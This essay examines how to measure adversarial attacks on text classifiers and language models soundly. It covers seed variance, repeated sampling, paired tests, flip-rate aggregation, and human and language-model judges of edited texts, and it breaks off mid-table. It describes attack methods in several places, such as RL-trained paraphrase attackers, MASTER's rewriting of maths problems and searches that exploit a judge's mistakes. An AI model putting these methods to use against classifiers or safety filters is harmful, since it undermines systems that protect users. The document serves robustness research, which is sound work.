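Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used reinforcement learning to train a paraphrasing model to attack sentiment classifiers. Training rewarded paraphrases that lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label and passed tests of meaning, grammar and length. The trained model writes 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one passes the tests and flips the classifier's decision.

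Each seed trains a new attacker, and a badly trained attacker does worse on most texts at once. Roth and colleagues trained three attackers for each combination of settings and found that their success rates varied substantially, which they describe as a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. For the main results, they kept the attacker that did best on a separate validation set. The best one on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews had a success rate of 85.5% with 48 queries, compared with 67.7% for TextFooler with an average of 52 queries.

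Selecting the best of three training runs on validation texts keeps luck with the test texts from inflating the result, but the result still benefits from the choice among runs. If the success rates of trained attackers follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5 points if the standard deviation between runs is 6 points. The published figure is realistic for someone who can train three attackers and keep the best, but someone who trains only one should expect a lower success rate. The genetic attack in the same comparison would also benefit from a choice among seeds, but only the trained attacker's figure is labelled "best run".

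Roth and colleagues also compared four ways of generating the paraphrases for diversity and fluency. For each, they used only the two runs with the highest success rates out of six (three seeds at each of two training temperatures), because they saw no benefit in comparing models that had failed to train properly. On average, the top two of six are 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. This choice hides how often training fails, because a method that works in two of six runs can look as good as one that works every time. It can also bias the fluency results. If attackers succeed more often by writing less natural text, the two strongest runs will be less fluent than a typical run.

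The paper's table of main results gives the best generation method a success rate of 85.5% on Rotten Tomatoes and 88.1% on the other data set, but its text gives 61.9% and 82.0%. The lower figures could be left over from an earlier draft or averages over seeds. If they are averages, choosing the best run added about 24 points on Rotten Tomatoes.

For a third data set, of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, Roth and colleagues report three-seed averages of 95.8% against BERT and 97.9% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These averages are not inflated by choosing lucky seeds, but Roth and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds.

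### Retraining the victim model

Training the victim model with a new seed changes which texts it misclassifies, and therefore which texts the attack has to flip. It also changes the model's weak points. Some recent evidence shows how large the seed's effect is, but little of it concerns flip rates directly.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports results for a detector of AI-written text trained with five seeds. On 53,738 texts, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) averaged 92.20% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. With so many texts, $V_{\text{within}}/n$ is tiny, so nearly all of this spread is run-level deviation. The paper concludes that the detector's gains in robustness don't depend on a lucky seed, but the small spread shows only that the final accuracy is stable. Showing that the gain is stable would also require repeated training of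 the version without the improvements.

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found that training their victim model with a second seed changed attack success by 1.1 points on average.

Language models that write text can vary more from seed to seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five copies of each model, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, and the seed only changed by how much.

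The largest differences come from image classifiers. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits ten times with different seeds. For each trained network, they tried to prove for 100 images that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel could alter the decision. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across the networks, but the share of images for which the proof succeeded had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, around a mean of 54.3%.

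Two features of the experiment make this contrast so sharp. Le and Cao stopped training each copy once it passed 99.4% accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. The limit of 0.007 is also where the average curve is steepest. The mean certified share fell from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a copy slightly more or less robust than average gets a very different result at 0.007. The same could happen in a text attack at an edit budget where many texts are close to flipping. Plotting one budget curve per trained copy would show whether the copies differ at every budget or mainly at that one.

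Le and Cao object to training several copies of a model and deploying the most robust, because this tunes the seed on the test set. They split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether copies that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for the digits, but as low as 0.311 for a second data set, images of the surface of Mars with and without frost.

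The variance formula may explain the difference. With 100 images, $V_{\text{within}}/n$ alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points between copies. At most of the pixel limits that Le and Cao tested on the Mars images, the standard deviation was only 5 to 6 points. Much of a seed's apparent robustness there may therefore be due to chance, which wouldn't carry over to other images.

### Flips without an edit

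If the victim model is a language model that samples its answers, it can give the wrong label to a text that nobody has edited. Suppose this happens 5% of the time. An attack that sends the text 50 times, with edits that have no effect whatever, will see at least one wrong label with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%.$$

Suppose a victim model's labels vary between runs, and it gives an edited text the wrong label 5% of the time. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would record a flip if it happened to get one of those errors. The evaluator can detect this by classifying the unedited text as many times as the attack queried the victim model, which shows how many "flips" occur by chance. The evaluator can also classify each successful edited text several more times. In this example, only 5% of the repeats would give the wrong label.

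Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, did both for MASTER, an attack that targets answers to maths problems instead of class labels. A language model rewrites a problem up to 15 times without changing its meaning, stopping if the target model gets it wrong. Hou and colleagues attacked only problems whose original version the target model had answered correctly. The table shows the two target models and two problem sets they used for the checks.

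| Target model | Problems | Unedited problem fails in equally many samples | Problem fails under MASTER | Correct answers when re-testing the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% | 46.5% |

Repeated sampling alone made the models fail on 39% to 78% of the problems, so MASTER's failure rate, taken at face value, greatly overstates the effect of the rewriting. Hou and colleagues conclude that the attack causes most of the failures, since MASTER has the higher rate in every row. But they ran the repeated samples at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the answers are), while MASTER's figures come from their main experiment, at a temperature of 0. At 0, an unedited problem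 would get nearly the same answer every time and would almost never fail. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't measure the effect of the rewriting at either temperature.

The last column comes from testing each successful rewrite five more times at a temperature of 0.6. The models got about half of these answers right. Hou and colleagues take this as proof that the weaknesses are reproducible, but the result would be easier to interpret alongside the models' accuracy on the unedited problems at the same temperature.

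MASTER needed an average of 4.4 queries per problem for the Llama model on GSM8K. As a rough estimate, if all problems were equally hard, a 68% chance of at least one failure in 4.4 samples would mean about 77% accuracy per sample, compared with 47% on the rewrites. For the DeepSeek model, which needed 11.6 queries, the same calculation gives 96% compared with 54%. The rewriting probably makes the problems harder, but many of the rewrites don't cause a wrong answer every time. An average of 47% could also mean that the model always fails on some rewrites and almost never on others. Reporting the number of failures out of five for each rewrite would show whether this is the case.

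Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of this randomness unless the deployed system also runs at 0, because doing so changes the model under test. It also may not make the result more precise. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With one sample per question, the variance per question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness within them. At a temperature of 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance is still 1/4, all of it between questions. Repeated sampling at the original temperature can bring the total close to 1/12, but at a temperature of 0 it does not reduce the variance.

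For a classifier that answers with a single token, Miller prefers to read each label's probability directly. The evaluator can then compare the probability of the wrong label before and after the edit without sampling.

### How many seeds

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose two attacks have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and the true difference between their flip rates is $\delta$. To detect it with 80% power (a probability of 80% that the test finds the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, each attack needs about

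$$S = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. For a difference of 5 points, this gives about 23 runs per attack if $\sigma$ is 6 points and about 3 if it is 2 points. These are normal approximations. Allowing for the fact that the evaluator has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs raises them to about 24 and 4.

The table turns the formula round and gives the smallest difference that a certain number of runs can detect with 80% power.

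| Runs per attack | $\sigma$ = 2 points | $\sigma$ = 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 points | 13.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 10.6 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 23 | 1.7 points | 5.0 points |

Roth and colleagues ran their experiments with three seeds, which is enough to compare attacks that differ greatly or whose results are stable across seeds, but not to establish a 5-point gap between attacks whose results vary a lot.

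In a small test set, $\sigma$ is larger than the run-level deviation because it also includes $V_{\text{within}}/n$. With 200 texts and $V_{\text{within}} = 0.10$, a run-level deviation of 2 points gives a $\sigma$ of 3 points, which raises the number of runs needed from 3 to 6. A deviation of 6 points gives a $\sigma$ of 6.4 points, which raises the number from 23 to 26.

If one attack is deterministic, only the other varies from seed to seed. The deterministic attack then needs one run, and the other needs about 12 if its $\sigma$ is 6 points.

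It is sensible to start with a few runs, estimate $\sigma$ and then decide how many more to do, but the first estimate can be far off. If five runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% interval for the true $\sigma$ runs from 3.6 to 17 points.

All these figures apply to a fixed set of texts. To conclude that one attack is better on texts of that kind in general, the evaluator also needs enough texts. In Miller's worked example, an evaluator needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose answers have no random variation.

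### Comparing two attacks on the same texts

A text that is easy or hard for one attack is usually so for others. Pairing the results, by comparing attacks text by text, removes this shared variation and makes the test more sensitive. In an example by Miller, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

For one run of each attack, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores texts on which both attacks succeeded or both failed. If $b$ texts flipped only under attack A and $c$ only under attack B, the test statistic is

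$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this is above 3.84. When $b + c$ is small, an exact binomial test is safer.

Suppose attack A flips 110 of 200 texts and attack B flips 94, a difference of 8 points.

| | Flipped by both | Only by A | Only by B | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mostly agree | 85 | 25 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Attacks often disagree | 60 | 50 | 34 | 3.0 |

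The difference is significant in the first row but not in the second, although the flip rates are the same. A reader who has only the two flip rates can't run this paired test. In an unpaired test, the difference has a standard error of 5.0 points and isn't significant in either row.

In the comparison from the previous section, the genetic search led TextFooler's search by 1.4 percentage points under strict constraints, on 1,000 texts. If that amounts to 14 texts, the lead would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two searches had different outcomes on at most 51 texts. Even then, the result would apply only to that run of the genetic search, and another seed might give a different result.

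McNemar's test also isn't valid on counts pooled across seeds. If each attack in the first row of the table ran five times with identical results, adding up the counts would raise the statistic from 7.5 to 37.6 without any new evidence.

Bootstrapping can handle several runs. The evaluator draws 200 texts from the 200 with replacement, keeps every run of each text drawn, and then calculates the difference between the attacks' mean flip rates. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. This procedure accounts for the choice of texts but not the choice of seeds. Roth and colleagues used a bootstrap test to show that training improved their paraphrasing model. If the test resampled only the texts, as is usual, the result applies to the chosen runs and doesn't show how often a new training run would do as well.

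*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a version of the bootstrap that draws both seeds and texts, and uses the same draws for both models being compared. When comparing two attacks, sharing the seed draws makes sense if both attacked the same five trained copies of a victim model. If the seeds only fix each attack's own random choices, seed 1 of one attack is unrelated to seed 1 of the other, so the evaluator should draw seeds separately for each attack.

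The bootstrap needs more than a handful of seeds. With three seeds, there are only ten different samples to draw, and on average the bootstrap captures only two-thirds of the variance between runs.

### Mean, any-of-k and all-of-k

There are three common ways to combine several runs into one flip rate. The mean is the average flip rate per run. Any-of-$k$ success counts a text if at least one of $k$ runs flips it, and all-of-$k$ success counts it only if every run does. If text $i$ flips with probability $p_i$ in each run and the runs are independent,

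$$\text{any-of-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(1 - (1-p_i)^k\bigr), \qquad \text{all-of-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^k.$$

The same mean can go with very different values of the other two. Here the mean is always 20%:

| How the texts behave | Any of five runs | All of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every text flips with a probability of 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| Half flip with a probability of 40%, half never flip | 46% | 0.5% |
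| A fifth always flip, the rest never flip | 20% | 20% |

A deterministic attack produces the last row. A random attack with the same mean looks more than three times as strong if the evaluator counts any success in five runs. The five runs also use five times as many queries, so a fair comparison would give the deterministic attack the same query budget.

Any-of-$k$ describes an attacker who can try repeatedly and see when an attempt has worked. The mean better suits an attacker with one attempt, such as someone whose account the system blocks after the first detection. A developer who wants test cases that fail reliably needs all-of-$k$.

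If each run uses a victim model trained with a different seed, any-of-$k$ is usually misleading, because an attacker can't choose which trained copy the operator deploys.

Any-of-$k$ can only rise with $k$, so a paper has to state the number of runs. To compare a paper that used two runs with one that used five, the evaluator can calculate the lower figure from the larger experiment. For a text that flipped in $f$ of $S$ runs, the chance that a random choice of $k$ runs includes a flip is

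$$1 - \binom{S-f}{k} \Big/ \binom{S}{k}.$$

A text that flipped once in five runs counts as 0.4 of a success for any-of-two. Averaging over the texts gives the flip rate.

### Overlap between the flipped sets

Two runs can have the same flip rate and flip different texts. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of texts that flipped in each run, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of texts that flipped in both runs divided by the number that flipped in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no text in common.

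In the earlier example with 200 texts, a flip rate of 50% and $V_{\text{text}} = 0.15$, two runs without a run-level deviation would each flip about 100 texts. The expected share of texts that flip in both runs is the square of the mean plus $V_{\text{text}}$, or 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, which is about 80 texts. About 120 texts would flip in at least one run, so the overlap is 80 out of 120, or 67%, and the other 40 would flip in only one run.

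The overlap has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If every text had the same probability $p$ of flipping, the expected overlap would be about $p/(2-p)$, which is 33% at a flip rate of 50% and 82% at a flip rate of 90%. A strong attack therefore has a high overlap even if it has no tendency to flip the same texts.

A chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa avoids this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the share of texts on which the runs agree, then divides by the largest possible value of that difference. In the example, the runs agree on 80% of the texts and would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. This is also the share of the total variance that lies between texts, 0.15 out of 0.25.

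*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examines how seeds affect both the overall scores and the individual predictions of fine-tuned language models, without attacks. It points out that earlier work studied overall scores but overlooked individual test points, and it introduces a measure of how consistent the predictions for each point are across seeds. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks, both scores and predictions varied considerably between seeds.

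For attacks, low overlap between seeds matters most when someone reuses the flipped texts. If a developer collects the flips from one run to test the next version of a detector, a different seed would have produced a different test set. If the detector's output is also random, some of the old flips would disappear on re-testing even without any change to the detector, and the new version would seem to have fixed them.

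### What repeated runs cannot correct

Confidence intervals and extra seeds address only random error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* says that two rates being compared must estimate the same quantity, a condition it calls conceptual coherence. This condition also applies to how an evaluator combines runs. Reporting any-of-five success for one attack and mean success for another violates it. In the table above, the attack in the first row would appear to win by 67% to 20% over an attack that flips exactly as many texts per run.

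The paper's second condition is measurement validity, which means that each success rate has to measure the intended quantity accurately. The texts have to represent the population that the conclusion is about, and whatever decides that an attempt has succeeded has to be right often enough. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected measured rate is

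$$t\,\alpha + u\,(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge counts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other.

In a text attack, the judge could be a similarity filter that decides whether a flip is valid. The filter may wrongly accept one attack's edits more often than another's. The paper therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack. The error rates in the example produce a measured gap of 14 points when the true gap is zero, and running a thousand seeds would only make the estimate of that false gap more precise.

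## What human readers say about the flipped texts

The most direct way to check whether a flip is valid is to show people the edited text and ask them to label it. If $h(x'_i)$ is the label they give, the valid flip rate is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i,\ f(x'_i) \neq y_i,\ h(x'_i) = y_i].$$

In the invented data set of 1,000 texts, the detector classified 900 correctly and the attack flipped 540 of those, a flip rate of 60%. Suppose people keep the original label on 70% of the flipped texts. Then 378 of the flips are valid, and the valid flip rate is 378 out of 900, or 42%. Because there are only two labels, the detector's new label on the other 162 texts matches the one people chose.

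People only have to read a random sample of the flipped texts to get an estimate. If they judge 70% of 100 sampled flips valid, the 95% interval is about ±9 points, which puts the valid flip rate between 37% and 47%.

### A study of nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks that replace words. The attacks targeted DistilBERT classifiers of film and service reviews, and no text was longer than 50 words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant read five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time. They labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

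| Attack | Correct label | Significantly below unedited texts | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | yes | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | yes | 55.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | yes | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | yes | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | yes | 65.5% |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | no | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | no | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | no | 63.9% |
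| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5% | no | 59.1% |
| All edited texts | 71.86% | yes | 60.33% |
| Unedited texts | 88.78% | – | 21.43% |

The results for BAE and CLARE are close to the 50% that guessing would give, though the readers may not have been guessing. CLARE's texts had the second-highest rating for clarity and tied for the lowest rating for preserving the original meaning, so many of them were probably readable reviews that expressed a different opinion from the original.

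The four attacks without a significant difference may still have changed some labels. With roughly 210 labels per attack and the study's 1% significance level, a drop has to be about six points to be significant, so FGA's drop of 4.6 points could be real.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the edits changed people's understanding of 28.14% of the texts. This is too high, because participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the texts that nobody had edited. Suppose readers make mistakes at that rate whether or not an edit has changed the meaning. If $v$ is the true share of edited texts that kept their label, then

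$$0.8878\,v + 0.1122\,(1 - v) = 0.7186,$$

which gives $v$ = 78%. The edits then changed the label of about 22% of the texts. With the same error rate among the readers in the invented example, the 70% would become 76%, and the valid flip rate would be about 45% instead of 42%.

None of the attacks produced texts nearly as natural as the unedited ones. Participants correctly identified texts as edited or unedited about 69% of the time, almost the same accuracy that Morris and colleagues had measured for TextFooler's edits. In a later part of the questionnaire, participants knew how many words the attack had changed and found 52.38% of them. Picking words at random would probably have found a little under 20%, because the researchers spread the perturbation rates evenly up to 40% (20% for two of the attacks).

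That even spread also affects the suspicion figures, since texts with more changed words looked more suspicious. An attack that usually changes 5% of the words would seem more natural in practice than it did here. The participants also knew that some texts had been altered, while most readers of an email or a review don't know that about what they're reading. Whether readers kept the original label didn't depend on the number of changed words.

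Oddly, the paper reports that people saw grammar errors more often in edited texts that they took for human writing, and saw fewer errors the more words the attack had changed. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that there are no errors, but the analysis may have counted it as an error. If so, both results reverse and make sense, and 73.0% of the edited texts with errors looked computer-altered, compared with 44.6% of those without.

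### When people write the edits

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB film reviews. Participants could only replace single words. The interface highlighted the words that most influenced the decision and showed the new prediction after each change. Participants had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on to the next.

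When participants could make any replacement they liked, they flipped 86% of the reviews. When they then had to preserve the meaning and keep the grammar correct, their success rate fell to 49%. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than that.

The same reviews then went through four automatic attacks. A separate group of people rated the sentiment of every edited review from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 ratings per text. Mozes and colleagues counted a review as negative if its mean rating was below 3 and positive if it was above 3. The fourth column of the table is the product of the second and third.

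| Attack | Flip rate | Flipped texts that kept their sentiment | Valid flips | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

(The query counts cover only flips that kept their sentiment, and for people they leave out the queries behind the highlighting.)

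People editing the texts kept the original sentiment least often, despite instructions to keep it. They could see the classifier's confidence after every change, and the easiest way to get a review classified as positive is to make it more positive. This explanation fits their failed attempts, 90% of which kept the original sentiment. The pattern is the same for BAE, where 82% of flipped texts and 97% of the rest kept it. Some of the flips were therefore correct, because the sentiment had changed.

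The percentages of texts that kept their sentiment are probably somewhat too high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with a mean rating of exactly 3.0. An edit that leaves readers undecided about a clearly negative review has changed the sentiment they perceive in it.

Among the flipped texts that kept their sentiment, the human edits were about as natural as the automatic ones. They lowered the average naturalness rating by 0.50 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler, and the difference wasn't significant. People's main advantage was that they needed far fewer queries.

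### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

In one of the IMDB reviews, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which reverses the meaning of the sentence. The raters still gave the edited review a sentiment of 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative. Whether this flip is valid therefore depends on whether people are asked to judge the label or whether the edit preserves the meaning.

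In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on BERT and had crowdworkers judge 100 word replacements from each. The workers saw a short fragment of the original text above the edited version, with the changed word highlighted, and rated the statement that the change preserves the fragment's meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The share of replacements with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

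An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement is acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

For TextFooler, this gives 24% for attacks that change one word, 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of words the attacks actually changed, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid. The claim that between 96% and 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning is based on these averages.

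The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But it could also make the estimate too low. For example, 48% of replacements might be acceptable in half the texts, where words have many good synonyms, and none in the other half. The average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of the two-word attacks would be valid, twice the formula's estimate.

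Some of the poor replacements come from a TextFooler setting that compares each version of a text with the previous one instead of the original. When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each version with the original at the same threshold, its flip rate on AG News fell from 85.0% to 25.0%.

The answers also depend on whether people understand the question. In a first test, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a note that the question is about meaning, not whether both words fit the context. They also suspect that people who compare two long texts without highlighting don't bother to look for the differences. In *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of attacks on the instructions given to language models, five volunteers judged that at least 85% of 100 edited prompts had the same meaning as the originals. The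 wording of the question may have contributed to this high figure, but so may the attacks themselves, which the developers had tuned to preserve meaning.

### How strict the rule is

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human labels to build the AdvGLUE benchmark from attacks on five language tasks. They report that around 90% of the edited texts either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. On SST-2, filtering cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%.

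Most of the rejected texts never reached a human reader, though. An automatic filter removed 60% to 80% of the texts, either because they didn't also fool two other classifiers or because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text, which passed only if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original. About 30% to 40% of these texts failed because the annotators disagreed, and about 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label. If both percentages are shares of all the texts the annotators saw, between 30% and 50% passed.

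Even that range doesn't describe flips in general. If an edit changes a text's true label, good classifiers should all change their decision, so requiring a text to fool three classifiers tends to select edits that changed the meaning. The 15% limit probably favors edits that preserved it.

TextBugger, which mostly introduces typos, did best of the attacks. On SST-2, annotators agreed on its texts before filtering with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for TextFooler. Readers can usually tell which word a typo stands for, but a bad synonym leaves the intended meaning unclear.

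How many texts keep their original label also depends on the rule for combining the annotators' answers. The table compares four rules, assuming every reader labels unedited texts correctly 88.78% of the time and edited texts 71.86% of the time, as in the study of nine attacks.

| Rule | Unedited texts | Edited texts |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 89% | 72% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 81% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 86% |
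| At least four of five | 90% | 57% |

With a flip rate of 60%, the valid flip rate would be between 34% and 52%. These figures assume that all texts are equally hard and that readers make independent mistakes. But readers will tend to agree about a text whose meaning has clearly changed, so extra readers will save fewer texts from rejection than the table suggests. The column for unedited texts is still a useful check, because a rule that rejects 10% of them would also reject some good edits. To reduce careless mistakes, Wang and colleagues employed only annotators who had correctly labelled at least 17 of 20 unedited training examples.

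These differences explain why the results for TextFooler vary so much. Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of its flips passed, compared with about 86% for Dyrmishi and colleagues, 9% on SST-2 for Wang and colleagues, and about 4% for Hauser and colleagues. The first two studies asked people for the sentiment of a whole text. The 9% also depends on the automatic filter, and Hauser and colleagues passed a flip only if every replacement preserved the meaning.

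### Language models as judges

Human labels are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model instead. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 alongside human raters, and *LBA* includes two ratings by GPT-4o.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reworded questions to make a language model give answers that the documents supplied with the question don't support. To test whether the rewording had preserved the meaning, they used a judge model to check whether the original and reworded questions entailed each other. An attack counted only if the entailment held in both directions.

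Running this check on every candidate would take too much computation for attacks that generate thousands of them. Those attacks instead use a threshold for sentence-vector similarity during the search, and the judge checks only their finished questions.

Judges can agree closely with people on simple questions. In *CamoDocs* (2026), which attacks language models through planted documents, a judge agreed with people 96.43% of the time on whether an output contained the correct answer. Both the judge and the annotators could compare the output with a known answer, which is not available when the question is whether two texts mean the same thing.

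A judge that does well on ordinary texts may not do well on attacked ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges of harmful output with human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, on the outputs of attacks. They also overstated how often the attacks succeeded. Judging harm is a different task from judging whether an edited text keeps its label, but attacks can produce strange text in both cases.

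An attack can also find the judge's mistakes by searching, as it can with a network that measures similarity. One attack that Sharma and colleagues tested rewrites a question repeatedly and receives a large penalty whenever a judge labels the meaning as changed. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of the rewrites that change the meaning. If an attack tries 20 such rewrites and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 88%. The evaluator should therefore use a different judge for the final check and measure that judge's error rate on the texts that the attack selected.

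If the judge and the victim model make the same mistakes, the error goes in the other direction and the valid flip rate comes out too low. In the extreme case, the judge is the victim model answering the same question, so it gives every flipped text the new label and the valid flip rate is zero, however good the edits are. In the invented data set, 378 of the 540 flips are valid. A judge that is wrong about 10% of the valid flips and 10% of the invalid ones accepts 356 texts, for a valid flip rate of 40%, which is close to the true 42%. If the judge instead makes the victim model's mistake on half of the valid flips, it accepts only 205 texts and the rate falls to 23%.

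This risk is lower when the judge compares the two texts than when it labels the edited text alone, but it remains because the judge could still misread the changed word the way the victim model did.

### Automatic quality scores

Rizzo, Lo Cascio and colleagues, in *Heuristic Quality Assessment of Textual Adversarial Examples*, a paper from 2026, do without human readers and language-model judges. They calculate five scores between 0 and 1 for each edited text. BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap with the original, a third score compares word vectors, and the other two measure how well the changed words fit the sentence and how much information they contribute. An edit is acceptable if

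$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} (1 - \phi_k) < \tau,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the $k$-th score and $\tau$ a threshold.

This sum lets good results on some scores offset a bad result on another, though the paper justifies it on the grounds that it prevents this. One score of 0.5 with four perfect scores gives a distance of 0.5, and so do five scores of 0.9. A separate minimum for each score would prevent such offsetting.

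Replacing the original constraints of two attacks with this test changed their average success rates only slightly, from 64.3% to 67.1% for a genetic attack and from 48.3% to 43.4% for particle swarm search. Rizzo and colleagues also report higher quality, but they measure it with the same five scores that the new constraint controls. Two separate tampering detectors provide better evidence. The one that flags unusual perplexity caught 32% of attacks, down from 37%, and the one that flags unusual sentence vectors caught 40%, down from 47%. The edits therefore became somewhat harder for software to spot, but the experiment doesn't test whether people would still give the texts their original labels.

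### Whether an edit has to go unnoticed

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack partly because they study attacks for different reasons. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that adversarial examples in general can be interesting as an unsolved research problem even if a real attacker would choose another method.

A flip does not count as a classifier error if the edit changed the text's meaning. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* says that an edit must not change the output the model *should* give, because that would defeat the purpose of an adversarial example. Hauser and colleagues argue that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data. They consider a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples much more valuable than one of 80% to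 90% with nonsensical words.

Many researchers also require that people don't notice the edit. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary, and adds that researchers use automatic measures because human checks are too expensive. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the requirement. The edit must either be hard to see, like a swapped character, or preserve the meaning even if it is plainly visible.

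Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, question whether security research should require changes to the text to be imperceptible. They introduce Advbench, a benchmark for security research, and report that their own attack method has higher practical value than earlier ones. Someone evading a real filter needs readers to understand the message, but may not need to hide the tampering from them. An insult full of symbols and misspellings still succeeds if it gets past the filter.

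Dyrmishi and colleagues object that spam, phishing and fake news have to convince a human reader. An email with strange vocabulary may pass the filter and then fail because the reader distrusts it. The argument is good for phishing but weak for insults, and the paper concludes that the right criteria depend on the threat.

The choice makes a large difference in the invented data set. The attack flipped 180 of the 450 harmful texts that the detector had caught. Suppose the harmful message survives in 70% of the flipped texts, and readers suspect tampering in 60% of the texts where it survives.

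| Aim | What people have to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the classifier's errors | Whether the text still has its original label | 378 of 900, or 42% |
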